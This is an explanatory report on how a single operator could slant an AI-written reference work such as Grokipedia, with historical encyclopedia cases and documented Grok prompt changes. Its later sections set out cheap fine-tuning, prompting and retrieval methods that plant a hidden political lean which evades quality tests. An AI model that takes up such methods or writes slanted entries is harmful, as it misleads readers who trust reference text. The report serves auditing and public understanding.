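# How a single owner or operator could steer the framing of an AI-written reference work

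## What does it mean to steer the framing of a reference work?

A reference work, such as an encyclopedia or a biographical dictionary, is a collection of articles that people consult for facts. An article's framing is the choice of what to include, what to put first, whom to cite and which words to use. Two articles about the same person can contain only true statements and still leave readers with opposite impressions if their framing differs.

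Slant is framing that consistently favours one side across many articles. Steering, or narrative engineering, means setting that slant deliberately, for many articles, from one point of control. This became a practical possibility in October 2025, when xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk founded, launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model writes and edits. A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and writes by predicting what comes next. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) calls Grokipedia the clearest current example of an AI-generated reference system. The operator is the person or organisation that controls the model and the site, and the owner is whoever ultimately controls the operator.

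### One politician, two entries

Take an invented politician, Dana Orrell, and suppose that five things about her are true:

1. She was mayor of Port Ansel from 2014 to 2022, and won her second term with 54 percent of the vote on a turnout of 31 percent.
2. The city's accounts show that its debt fell by a third in those years, a figure she often quotes in speeches.
3. Her budgets closed four of the city's eleven public libraries.
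4. Her office awarded a $12 million road contract without competitive bidding. The *Courier*, a local newspaper, questioned the contract; the city auditor then confirmed the lack of bidding and found no sign that Orrell had gained from it.
5. Unemployment in the city fell from 9 to 6 percent while she was in office, and fell by about as much in the country as a whole.

A favourable entry might read:

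> Dana Orrell is a politician who led Port Ansel through its financial recovery. During her two terms as mayor (2014–2022) the city's debt fell by a third and unemployment dropped from 9 to 6 percent. Voters returned her to office with 54 percent of the vote. She streamlined the library service from eleven branches to seven. The *Courier*, a local newspaper, questioned a road contract; the city auditor found no sign that Orrell had gained from it.

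A hostile entry might read:

> Dana Orrell is a former mayor of Port Ansel (2014–2022) whose office awarded a $12 million road contract without competitive bidding, the city auditor found. Orrell shut four of the city's eleven public libraries. She won her second term on a turnout of 31 percent. Orrell says the city's debt fell by a third under her. Unemployment also fell, in line with the national trend.

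A fact-checker going line by line would find nothing to correct in either entry. The favourable entry leaves out the turnout, the national fall in unemployment and the lack of competition for the contract. The hostile entry leaves out her share of the vote and the auditor's finding that she gained nothing. Omissions like these can mislead because readers fill in the gaps themselves. Readers who see only that she won 54 percent of the vote may assume she had broad support, when turnout was 31 percent and only about one registered voter in six chose her.

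The favourable entry ends with the contract, and the hostile one begins with it. The entries also differ more subtly in attribution. The fall in debt is a matter of record, and the favourable entry states it as fact. The hostile entry adds "Orrell says", which is true but makes an accounting figure look like a politician's boast. The favourable entry uses attribution to weaken criticism of the contract, attributing the doubts to a newspaper and only the reassurance to the auditor. The entries also use different words for what happened to the same four libraries, "streamlined" in the favourable one and "shut" in the hostile one.

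A fairer entry would give both halves of each fact, but its writer would still have to choose what to put first and which verb to use for the libraries. Every article has some framing, so framing alone is not evidence that someone steered it.

Real articles show something close to the Orrell pattern. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and mapped them as networks of actors and the relations between them. The networks were largely similar, so Grokipedia mostly kept Wikipedia's account of who did what to whom. The main differences were in the evaluative language, which was more moralising and more concerned with conflict in Grokipedia. This is a difference in framing but not yet a slant, because a more combative tone does not in itself favour one side.

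### Slant, accident and intent

Nobody could tell from the hostile entry alone whether Port Ansel's encyclopedia was slanted, because the entry's author might have been careless or in a hurry. Stronger evidence would be a pattern over hundreds of entries, with mayors from Orrell's party regularly getting the hostile treatment and their opponents the favourable one. Checking for such a pattern takes an audit, a systematic outside measurement of a reference work's content or editing record. Few people can read thousands of articles closely, so auditors sometimes use an LLM judge, a language model that rates texts, here for neutrality. This saves a great deal of labour, but the judge may itself be biased.

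Factual errors are a different problem from steered framing. The journalist Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, reported that Grokipedia had two entries on him, one of which mixed his career with that of a baseball coach of the same name. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, found that the entry on the Canadian singer Feist copied Wikipedia's except for one added line, which said that her father died in May 2021 and cited an article from 2017. Neither mistake seems to serve anyone's interest. Mistakes like these don't favor a particular view, and a reader with the right document can settle them.

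A correlated error is a mistake or leaning that points the same way across articles because they share a cause, such as having all been written by one model. If the text a model learned from describes one party's mayors more favorably, the model will tend to do the same, even if nobody asked it to. This unprompted slant is called latent bias. Prompted bias is slant that a model produces because someone instructed it to take a side.

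Steering and latent bias can look identical on the page, which is the main difficulty in judging any real case. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) note in *What did Elon change?* that early press reports and spot checks found Grokipedia entries that seemed to lean toward Musk's politics, but either latent bias or steering could explain that lean. Establishing steering requires evidence about the operator, such as the instructions it gave or a change in the articles that follows a change in the model.

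Steering does not require bad faith. An owner who believes that existing encyclopedias are slanted will see a push in the other direction as a correction. That push is still steering if it results in a consistent lean that someone chose.

### Where an operator can intervene

A language model writes piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. After "As mayor, Orrell", the continuations "closed four libraries" and "streamlined the library service" are both fluent and true. The model's training and instructions determine which is more likely, and much of framing consists of small choices like this one.

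An operator can influence the framing of entries through system prompts, fine-tuning and retrieval. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives a model before every task. A single instruction to lead with a mayor's financial record would apply to every mayor in the encyclopedia. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples, which changes its default behaviour. After training on a few thousand entries in the favourable style, a model might keep writing that way without being instructed to. In retrieval, software looks up sources and passes them to the model while it writes. If the software ranks Orrell's press releases above the auditor's report, the model may never receive the information about the missing bids, and even an impartial model would then write a lopsided entry.

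### Why an encyclopedia makes a good target

Readers can discount what they recognise as advocacy. Someone who opens Orrell's campaign website, or a newspaper column by her rival, expects a case for one side. An encyclopedia entry gives no such warning. It has an even tone and many footnotes, and people open it for facts, often about a subject they do not know well. This makes omission effective, because readers of the hostile entry would notice that the auditor's reassurance was missing only if they already knew about it.

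Comparing two encyclopedias would reveal such gaps, but someone who has just found an answer has little reason to look it up again elsewhere. Readers who do compare may miss the gaps if they check only the introductions. Triedman and Mantzarlis, two researchers at Cornell Tech, scored how closely passages in Grokipedia match their counterparts in Wikipedia. They found that the introductions matched most closely and that similarity declined at a roughly steady rate through the rest of the article.

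Wikipedia's volunteer editors have rules that deal directly with framing. The neutral point of view policy requires articles to represent the significant views in reliable published sources fairly and in proportion to their prominence there. Editors are supposed to attribute opinions to the people who hold them, state uncontested facts plainly and avoid loaded words. Under the verifiability policy, readers must be able to check that the material comes from a reliable source.

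Both Orrell entries could satisfy verifiability with a footnote on every line and still fail on neutrality. Putting "Orrell says" in front of a figure from the city's accounts is a clear breach. Protection against slant therefore depends mostly on the neutrality rule, which takes judgement to apply. The rule doesn't guarantee compliance, and Musk complains that Wikipedia's judgements lean left, but almost anyone can contest them by editing the article or arguing on its public discussion page. When a model writes the articles, the operator has a large influence on those judgements.

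### Grokipedia in outline

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as version 0.1, with 885,279 articles. That was only about 12 percent of the number in English Wikipedia, but Triedman and Mantzarlis found that the matching Wikipedia articles drew roughly 69 percent of that site's page views in the same month. Grokipedia started, in other words, with the subjects that people look up. Version 0.2 followed on 21 November 2025 and version 0.3 on 30 September 2026. By August 2026 the site had about six million articles according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*.

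The author is Grok, the company's own language model, though at launch much of the text came from Wikipedia. About 56 percent of the articles that Triedman and Mantzarlis collected carried a notice that Grokipedia had adapted them from Wikipedia under its free licence. On a similarity score where 1 means identical, these articles averaged 0.90 against their Wikipedia counterparts, and the rest averaged 0.77. Triedman and Mantzarlis suggested, based on this gap, that xAI may have used different prompts for the two groups. The score is calculated by converting short passages into lists of numbers that roughly capture their meaning and comparing the lists, so replacing "shut" with "streamlined" would probably barely change it. A high score is therefore good evidence that an article was copied, but weak evidence that it treats its subject the same way Wikipedia does.

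Readers cannot edit Grokipedia. Registered members can only suggest changes, which Grok reviews. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) regards this as the biggest difference from Wikipedia. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) likewise contrasts Wikipedia's open, community-based editing with a system in which an AI stands between readers and every editorial decision. Grok also makes changes unprompted, and has done so since the launch except for a halt between April and September 2026.

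The operator has changed its name twice. xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026 and became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. In October, President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" to replace "AI", and Musk said the company would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. The full name in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) is SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC.

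Those terms describe Grokipedia as "an online collection of knowledge" and offer it, like the company's other services, with no warranty of accuracy or reliability. They also include a warning not to rely on "Output" as the truth, but they define "Output" to include the chatbot's answers and expressly exclude Grokipedia's text.

### The chain that the risk depends on

For steering to mislead people on a large scale, four things have to happen in turn:

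1. An operator sets a slant.
2. The model carries it into many articles.
3. Readers absorb it, or other AI systems absorb it and pass it on.
4. Nobody notices, or nobody who notices can correct it.

The chain can break at any point. The model may follow an instruction in some articles and ignore it in most. Readers may skim past the loaded verbs or disbelieve them, and a journalist may spot the pattern within a week. If, for illustration, each link had a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all four would hold about 24 percent of the time. Strong evidence for one link cannot make up for weak evidence for another.

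For Grokipedia, the starting point of the first two links is public. According to PolitiFact, Musk said on the *All-In* podcast that his team had instructed Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". This shows how far a single instruction can reach, but not that it introduced a slant, because Musk described an order to fix mistakes and add context. But he had also called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda", so his idea of a mistake may well have included framing he disliked.

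The operator influences both the first link and the last, so the two are not independent. SpaceXSI controls the model that writes the articles, and the same model decides readers' objections to them. A reader who wanted the hostile entry to mention that Orrell gained nothing from the contract would have to ask the model that left this out, and the operator could change how the model handles such requests as easily as it could change the entry.

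## How were reference works steered before AI could write them?

Governments, companies and small groups of volunteers slanted encyclopedias before language models could write them. They had to work through other people, such as paid contributors and fellow editors, which was usually slow and tended to leave traces.

### The Great Soviet Encyclopedia

The Communist Party controlled the Great Soviet Encyclopedia, which came out in three editions between 1926 and 1978. Earlier Russian encyclopedias had included contradictory opinions, but this one was supposed to give readers a single worldview based on Marxist philosophy, as Vladimirsky recounts in *Knowledge is Power* (2019). The Party steered the first edition largely by controlling who worked on it. Department editors had to be Party members, and several committees had to approve each appointment. A 1949 decree explicitly ordered the second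 edition's editors to show that socialist culture was superior to capitalist culture.

The work took far more labour than its planners had expected. They wanted 25 volumes within three years, but the first edition took 21 years and ran to 65 volumes. Contributors usually received 240 roubles per printer's sheet, when a skilled worker earned about 40 roubles a month. At that rate, the writers' fees for a 26-sheet volume equalled about thirteen years of a skilled worker's wages, not counting editing or printing.

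Politics also changed faster than the encyclopedia could be printed. Ten of the twelve department editors listed in the first volume died or fell victim to repression, which Vladimirsky connects with Stalin's purges of 1937–38. In June 1937 the editor-in-chief, Otto Schmidt, told the Party leadership that many biographies and policy entries needed rewriting. He proposed a special binding that would make ideologically incorrect pages easy to replace.

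The publisher evidently still had no such binding when Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, fell from power in 1953. Early the next year, according to Brumberg, subscribers to the second edition received a letter recommending that they remove his biography. The letter listed the pages to take out of Volume V and, Time reported, suggested using "scissors or a razor blade". It came with replacement pages that filled the gap with material on Beria's alphabetical neighbours, including the Bering Sea.

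The letter revealed the change because it had to go to everyone who owned the volume, including libraries abroad. The University of California's library in Berkeley had its replacement pages by April 1954, and any subscriber who ignored the advice could compare the two versions. Party control continued for decades. As late as 1989, ideologues were pressing the editors for reverent descriptions of Lenin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When Facts Become Fiction* (1991).

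### Croatian Wikipedia

A small group can take over a language edition of Wikipedia, even though there is no editor-in-chief for a party to appoint. A group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian edition from about 2011 to 2020. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) traces how this happened, using interviews with 15 people who edit or help oversee Wikipedia.

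Administrators are volunteers who can block other accounts and delete pages. The Croatian group made its decisions in private chats and gave key positions to friends, including the role that lets its holder check whether one person is running several accounts. Members of the group ran multiple accounts, known as sockpuppets, to rig votes for administrators. Interviewees also recalled the group using ordinary rules against its opponents. One administrator cited the policy against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the site's far-right bias. Others repeatedly deleted edits on LGBT subjects for supposed faults of language or style.

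The article on Jasenovac, a camp where Croatia's fascist wartime regime murdered Serbs, Jews and Roma, shows how this affected the content. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called Jasenovac a "concentration and extermination camp", but between 2017 and 2020 Croatian Wikipedia called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave the much lower victim estimates of known Holocaust deniers the same weight as historians' counts, which made an established death toll look disputed. Some articles contained outright falsehoods. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* cites the claim that Hitler attacked Poland after Poles had committed genocide against Germans.

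Editors began complaining about this around 2007, and news stories followed from 2010, according to Smallbones (2021) in *Croatian Wikipedia*, an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. In 2013 a Facebook page started publishing the worst examples. The group still kept control until 2020, when Wikipedia's wider community banned the group's leading administrator from all the sister projects.

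In June 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, published a 61-page assessment of the Croatian Wikipedia by an anonymous outside expert. The expert called the case "project capture" and blamed it partly on the 2003 decision to set up separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions for what is arguably one language. Editors then sorted themselves by viewpoint, and the Croatian edition lost the people most likely to object. The Foundation's head of trust and safety conceded to Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood this risk.

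The split alone cannot explain the capture, because Serbian Wikipedia came out of the same split and largely escaped capture. Kharazian and colleagues think the difference was in how the two projects were run. An early leader of the Serbian edition wanted to give administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, so power spread quickly among people who disagreed about politics. The edition also had written rules for removing administrators, which the Croatian one lacked. This explanation is plausible, but interviews about two projects are not enough to confirm it. Serbian Wikipedia also had more active editors, about 318 a month compared with 181 on the Croatian edition, and the Foundation's expert saw signs of possible far-right editing there as well.

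The Croatian group needed very little money, but because anyone could still change an article, its members had to keep watching the list of recent edits and undoing the ones they disliked, year after year.

### Ruwiki, a copy of Russian Wikipedia

An operator can copy an encyclopedia instead of fighting its editors. Wikipedia's licence and software both allow anyone to copy it and run the copy, called a fork, under different rules. In June 2023, Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched Ruwiki, a fork of Russian Wikipedia, with the declared aim of complying with Russian law.

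Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, measured what Ruwiki's editors had altered by September of that year. For every article title in Russian Wikipedia, they fetched Ruwiki's latest version and looked for it in the original article's edit history. A match meant that Ruwiki had copied the page unchanged. Otherwise, someone at Ruwiki had edited it, and the researchers compared it with the last version the two sites shared.

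Of the 1,925,452 pages studied, 97.3 percent were exact copies of Russian Wikipedia's pages and 0.9 percent were missing or inaccessible. Ruwiki's editors had changed only 33,664 pages, or 1.75 percent, and almost half of those had changes only to things such as tags, references or formatting, not to the text. But the originals of the changed pages drew about 14 percent of Russian Wikipedia's page views. That figure measures interest in the subjects, not how many people read Ruwiki's versions. The originals were also contentious, with Wikipedia editors undoing one another's changes almost twice as often as on the pages that Ruwiki left alone.

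Many of the edits were tiny. In one article, Ruwiki's editors changed the location of a lake in the Dnipro delta from "Kherson region, Ukraine" to the "Kherson region of Russia", asserting a territorial claim that Ukraine rejects. Another article said that a man was under international sanctions because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The revised sentence says that he is on the sanctions lists of the European Union, the United States, Britain and other countries, which is true, but it omits the reason, the fact readers most need to understand it.

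To sort the changes by topic, the researchers had a small language model summarise each one, grouped similar summaries by computer, and had the model move those in the wrong group. About 24 percent of the changes reassigned Ukrainian territory to Russia or to the self-declared republics in Donetsk and Luhansk. Another 11 percent replaced terms such as "invasion" and "war", and 8 percent adjusted passages on sanctions. Much of the rest was routine maintenance or legal labelling, such as tags on articles about medicines. These shares are approximate because the model checked its own sorting, and it judged 92 percent of the changes to be in a fitting group. Ruwiki had also altered 77.5 percent of the pages that concern both Ukraine and Russia, a figure that doesn't depend on the model.

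Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that Ruwiki may have used paid workers, because about 53 percent of its edits fell within weekday office hours, compared with 40 percent on Russian Wikipedia. They note that Russian Wikipedia's volunteers may simply live in more time zones. They left out articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch, so at least 1.75 percent of the site differs from the original.

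### Chinese encyclopedias under content rules

The Chinese technology company Baidu launched Baidu Baike in 2006. It looks like Wikipedia, with registered users writing the articles, but the content has to meet the Chinese government's requirements. This kind of control needs much less rewriting than Ruwiki's did, because writers who know the rules will mostly avoid the forbidden subjects themselves.

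Qiuwen Baike is closer to Ruwiki. It is a fork of Chinese Wikipedia that follows Chinese government policy, launched in June 2023 by former members of a group called Wikimedians of Mainland China. In September 2021, after investigating the group, the Wikimedia Foundation had banned seven users from mainland China from all its sites, and twelve others had lost their administrative powers. Qiuwen Baike's editors have to verify a mainland phone number or get a waiver from the administrators, so most of them probably know the authorities could identify them.

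It is harder to say how much these rules alter articles than it is for Ruwiki. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of Qiuwen's altered pages, although Trokhymovych and colleagues designed their method to work on other forks. Baidu Baike did not start as a copy, so there is no original to compare it with line by line. Outsiders have long known about the restrictions in general terms, and the American business press was calling the site censored by 2007. But China has blocked Wikipedia in all languages since 2019, so the readers who would benefit most from a comparison have trouble making one.

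### Do owners change content, or do audiences?

An owner may matter little in an open market if outlets lean the way their audiences already lean, because a new owner inherits the same audience. Local television in the United States provided a good test of this in September 2017, when the Sinclair Broadcast Group, a conglomerate with a conservative reputation, bought a smaller company's stations. Ten of those stations, in seven local markets, had their own news programmes.

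Researchers used transcripts of weekday news from 743 stations, covering June to December of that year, to compare each purchased station with its local rivals before and after the sale. If the purchased stations moved right by three points on a slant scale while their rivals moved right by one, the researchers would attribute the other two points to the purchase. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of the season's news and of any lean a station already had. They scored the slant of each station's national political coverage by how much it used phrases typical of Republican or Democratic members of Congress.

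After the sale, the stations Sinclair bought spent about three percentage points more of their airtime on national politics than expected from the comparison, an increase of roughly a quarter on the average level. They spent about one and a half points less on local politics. Their slant, which had been slightly left, moved right by about one standard deviation, a typical gap between one station and the average station. Their audiences did not grow, as they should have if Sinclair had been giving viewers what they wanted. The estimated change was a loss of about 600 households for a programme that typically had 25,000, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

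Politics was probably not the only motive. Sinclair's stations also increased their coverage of the scandals around President Trump, which did not help his party. National stories are cheap for a company with many stations, because it can produce a segment once and send it to all of them. The researchers also covered only a few months after the sale, so viewers may not have had time to react.

Some evidence points against a political effect. The University of Colorado Boulder (2021) described a study of six stations that found no clear conservative shift after Sinclair took over, and less coverage of party politics. Six stations may be too few to reveal a shift like the one described above, and the larger comparison with local rivals should carry more weight. Later work on more than 600 stations found that Sinclair's purchases cut local coverage by about a tenth, but that the direction of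 the change differed between companies. This suggests that the effect depends on who the owner is, not just on how large it is.

The Sinclair purchase shows that a new owner can shift the slant of existing outlets within months, without any demand from the audience. This evidence comes from television news, though, and none of the four encyclopedia cases offers as clean a comparison.

### What held these efforts back

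Human labour limits how much a project like Ruwiki can rewrite. Its editors changed the text of about 18,500 pages. If each page took ten minutes, the work would have taken around 3,100 hours, or three months for six people working full time. It may have taken less, since search-and-replace could have handled many of the place names. At ten minutes a page, all 1.9 million pages would take one person about 160 years. An operator with human editors therefore has to choose which subjects to slant, and may have to leave a slant out of date when the official line changes, as the Soviet publisher did in 1937. A language model removes most of this limit because it can rewrite an article for very little money.

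People are also harder to direct than their numbers alone would suggest. At Sinclair, some experienced anchors resigned over the partisan segments, and other staff complained publicly. The company responded with contracts that made it costlier to leave. Critics of Croatian Wikipedia included editors who knew what was happening inside and whom the administrators had blocked or driven away. An operator that needs few people to write its articles has fewer people who might refuse or talk to a journalist.

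People can see differences between versions only when they have records to compare. Trokhymovych and colleagues could find Ruwiki's changes because both sites kept their edit histories and the original was still online. The Jasenovac article stood out because other language editions described the same camp. An operator that publishes no edit history can hide its changes from everyone except people who saved the earlier text, however many editors it employs.

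Even full exposure did not bring a quick correction. Croatian Wikipedia's leading administrator was banned seven years after the Facebook page about the site appeared, and the ban was possible only because a wider Wikipedia community had authority over the group. Readers of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia had nobody comparable to appeal to, because the government itself had ordered the slant.

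## How can one operator set the slant of many articles at once?

The Soviet editors and the Croatian administrators had to slant their encyclopedias one article at a time. An operator with a language model can change the system that writes the articles, which affects everything it writes afterward. Some changes take a sentence and a few minutes, while others take months of training. Several quick changes to Grok are publicly documented, with dates and the company's own explanations.

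### From a topic to a published page

STORM, a research system that Shao and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2024, writes Wikipedia-style articles given only a topic. It first reads the tables of contents of Wikipedia articles on related subjects to build a list of perspectives on the topic. For each perspective, a language model plays both a writer who asks questions and an expert who answers them from web search results. A filter drops sources that are unreliable under Wikipedia's guidelines. The model then drafts an outline, writes each section with citations, cuts repetition and adds an introduction.

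Experienced Wikipedia editors who reviewed STORM's articles found that bias from the web sources had carried over into the text, even though no one had tried to slant the articles. An operator who wanted to slant them could do so at any step of the process.

If the operator of Port Ansel's encyclopedia wants the mayors to look bad, it can have the model rewrite their entries and copy everything else from Wikipedia. Copying saves money, and it means an audit of the whole site would find it nearly identical to Wikipedia on average. At the search stage, the operator decides which websites the model may use and the order of the results. At the outline stage, it could give every mayor a "Controversies" section, and the model would then look for something to put there, even for a mayor with a clean record.

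Drafting depends on the system prompt and on how the operator trained the model. Many systems then have a model check the draft. If it checks each sentence against the sources, both Orrell entries will pass, because every sentence in them is true. A neutrality check would catch more, but it would apply whatever definition of neutrality the operator wrote.

The operator also decides when to publish and when to run the whole process again. Grokipedia, for example, had a major rewrite on 14 March 2026. Its operator also decides which reader corrections to accept.

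Less is public about Grokipedia's pipeline than about STORM's. Its topics came from Wikipedia, according to Musk, who said on 31 October 2025 that his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and change them. Jason Koebler of 404 Media, a technology news site, noticed stray text in some Grokipedia pages, such as "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki", which suggests that Grok had been told not to cite Wikipedia. A rule like that can have an innocent purpose, since an encyclopedia that cites another encyclopedia is not much use to readers, but the operator could probably exclude any other source across the whole site just as easily.

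### Which sources the model sees

In February 2025 Grok briefly left out search results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, attributed this to an employee who had changed the system prompt without approval. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, he added that the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people at the company could really change the prompt without review.

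If Babuschkin's account is right, Musk did not order this change, so it is not evidence that the owner was steering. But it shows how little effort steering takes. One person edited some instructions, and a whole category of sources disappeared from Grok's answers until somebody complained.

More recent evidence suggests that sources can strongly affect what Grok writes. Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked chatbots which candidate to choose in nearly 500 elections. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), Grok recommended the Republican in 92 percent of the elections and relied partly on conservative sources. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases.

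The search results may have produced the lean, but a model that cannot look up the candidates in a local race has a good reason to decline anyway. The researchers also found additional instructions, hidden from users, in some of Grok's queries, so the prompt may have contributed to the lean too.

Readers of an encyclopedia would find this kind of control hard to detect, because every footnote would still lead to a real page that supports the sentence it follows.

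### What a few lines of instructions did to Grok

In May 2025, Grok began repeating the "white genocide" conspiracy theory about South Africa in its public replies on X, Musk's social network. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* attributes this to a staff member who had added a warning on the subject to the system prompt without consulting anyone. At the time, xAI similarly blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, according to NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*.

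xAI itself made the changes that followed in the summer. In June a user complained about Grok's answer that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Musk replied that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI updated Grok's instructions over the weekend of 4 July, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The new instructions also told Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased, according to Fortune (2025).

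The New York Times later measured the effect of these instructions. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, and repeated them with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. This is close to an experiment, because the instructions are the main thing that changes between runs.

One of the questions was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok replied that it could not say "without neutral statistics". With the prompt from 6 July, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. FlowingData (2025) quotes the Times as reporting that, by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about the government and the economy.

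xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. The Times asked it the same questions, and its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This is the best evidence that the lean in the public version came from the prompt. If it had been latent bias, the business version should have had it too.

At least one change is also linked to the owner personally. When a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk was displeased and said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was "low fertility rates", which WBUR (2025) notes is in line with Musk's view.

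All of this concerns a chatbot, though. xAI's published prompts for Grok's replies on X do not reveal the instructions the model gets when it writes an encyclopedia entry. The July record makes it more plausible that Musk would steer Grokipedia and shows that the company knows how, but proof that he does would have to come from Grokipedia itself.

### Training a lean into the model

Fine-tuning changes a model more deeply than a prompt does. It is also harder to detect, because even publishing every prompt the operator used would not reveal the slant.

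In an early and well-known demonstration, David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, tuned one of OpenAI's models to give right-leaning answers. The training set had about 5,300 questions with answers, and the computing cost $300. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, published an account of the model, called RightWingGPT, in 2023.

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a newer model, GPT-3.5. Rozado trained a right-wing version on 31,848 snippets of text (6.8 million tokens, or about 5 million English words) from magazines such as *National Review*, authors such as Thomas Sowell, and right-leaning answers generated by a model. A left-wing version was trained on 34,434 snippets (7.6 million tokens). Both versions moved in the intended direction on political questionnaires, though Rozado charted the results without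 giving scores.

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, had models write policy recommendations and comments on 290 public figures, which is closer to writing a biography than answering a questionnaire is. The right-wing model's recommendations leaned right, and its tone towards politicians of each side matched its training. Its vocabulary changed much less, using phrases typical of Republicans in Congress only slightly more than phrases typical of Democrats. Rozado thinks this may be because the Republican phrases are rarer in everyday English. An operator therefore could not assume that a model trained to take one side would also adopt that side's wording.

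Rozado also tested 20 ordinary chatbots, and all of them leaned left to some degree. An early version of Grok had the second-smallest lean. So an operator who doesn't try to steer the model may still publish a slanted encyclopedia, and one who wants to push it to the right has to overcome the model's existing lean.

Later work has used much less data. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tuned GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on 200 questions and answers about economics. They prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions of the answers. All were factually defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's automatic screening of training data. Each model needed about 183,000 tokens of training, which would cost less than five dollars at, say, $25 per million tokens.

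One test they used was the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions. Negative scores mean left on its economic scale and libertarian on its social scale.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | −8.38 | −8.10 |
| Right-leaning answers, academic tone | −4.00 | −6.62 |
| Right-leaning answers, chatbot tone | +1.38 | −5.95 |
| Balanced answers, academic tone | −3.50 | −5.74 |
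| Left-leaning answers, academic tone | −10.00 | −9.49 |

The balanced answers moved the model slightly further right than the right-leaning answers in the same tone did, so the slant of the data cannot explain that shift on this test. Perhaps training on any dry economics text makes this model less likely to agree strongly with left-wing propositions. The move to +1.38 is harder to explain this way, but Graham and colleagues give no score on this test for balanced answers in a chatbot tone.

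Questionnaires like this one are generally unreliable. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that scores change significantly with prompt wording and fine-tuning, and that these two effects interact.

Graham and colleagues also had their models answer open questions on subjects far from economics, such as criminal justice and health, and used an LLM judge to score the replies from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The right-leaning version moved 0.19 to the right on average and the left-leaning one 0.17 to the left. Three other judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, largely agreed with these scores. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so an ordinary quality test would not have revealed the change.

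An operator may not need to train the model to slant articles on one known subject. When Graham and colleagues put five of the sample answers into the untuned model's prompt, they got about 80 percent of the rightward shift on economic questions that training had produced, and about 70 percent of the leftward one. Putting right-leaning samples in the prompt had almost no effect on unrelated subjects, while training on them shifted every category. Prompting is therefore the better tool for an operator who knows which articles to slant, and fine-tuning is better for one who wants to give the model a general outlook.

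Other work suggests that a political slant trained on some topics often spreads to others. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) studied this in four models, tuning each on six political topics. The tuning used a single graphics processor, so hardware is no obstacle for an operator working at that scale.

These results probably overstate what 200 examples would do in a commercial product. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal amount of neutral text, the leftward shift fell by about half and the rightward one nearly vanished. The shifts were also smaller in Google's Gemma 3, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. A company that trains its model on a wide range of material would need more slanted data to get the same effect, though it could easily generate that data.

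An operator that controls the model's internals can also shift its political lean while it is running, without retraining it or adding instructions to the prompt. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes doing this by altering the output of certain attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. The operator could presumably turn the alteration on for some articles and off for others.

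### Musk's plan to rewrite the training data

Musk has proposed a more ambitious method. In June 2025 he wrote on X that xAI would use the next version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain the model on the result. He said the existing data contained too much garbage.

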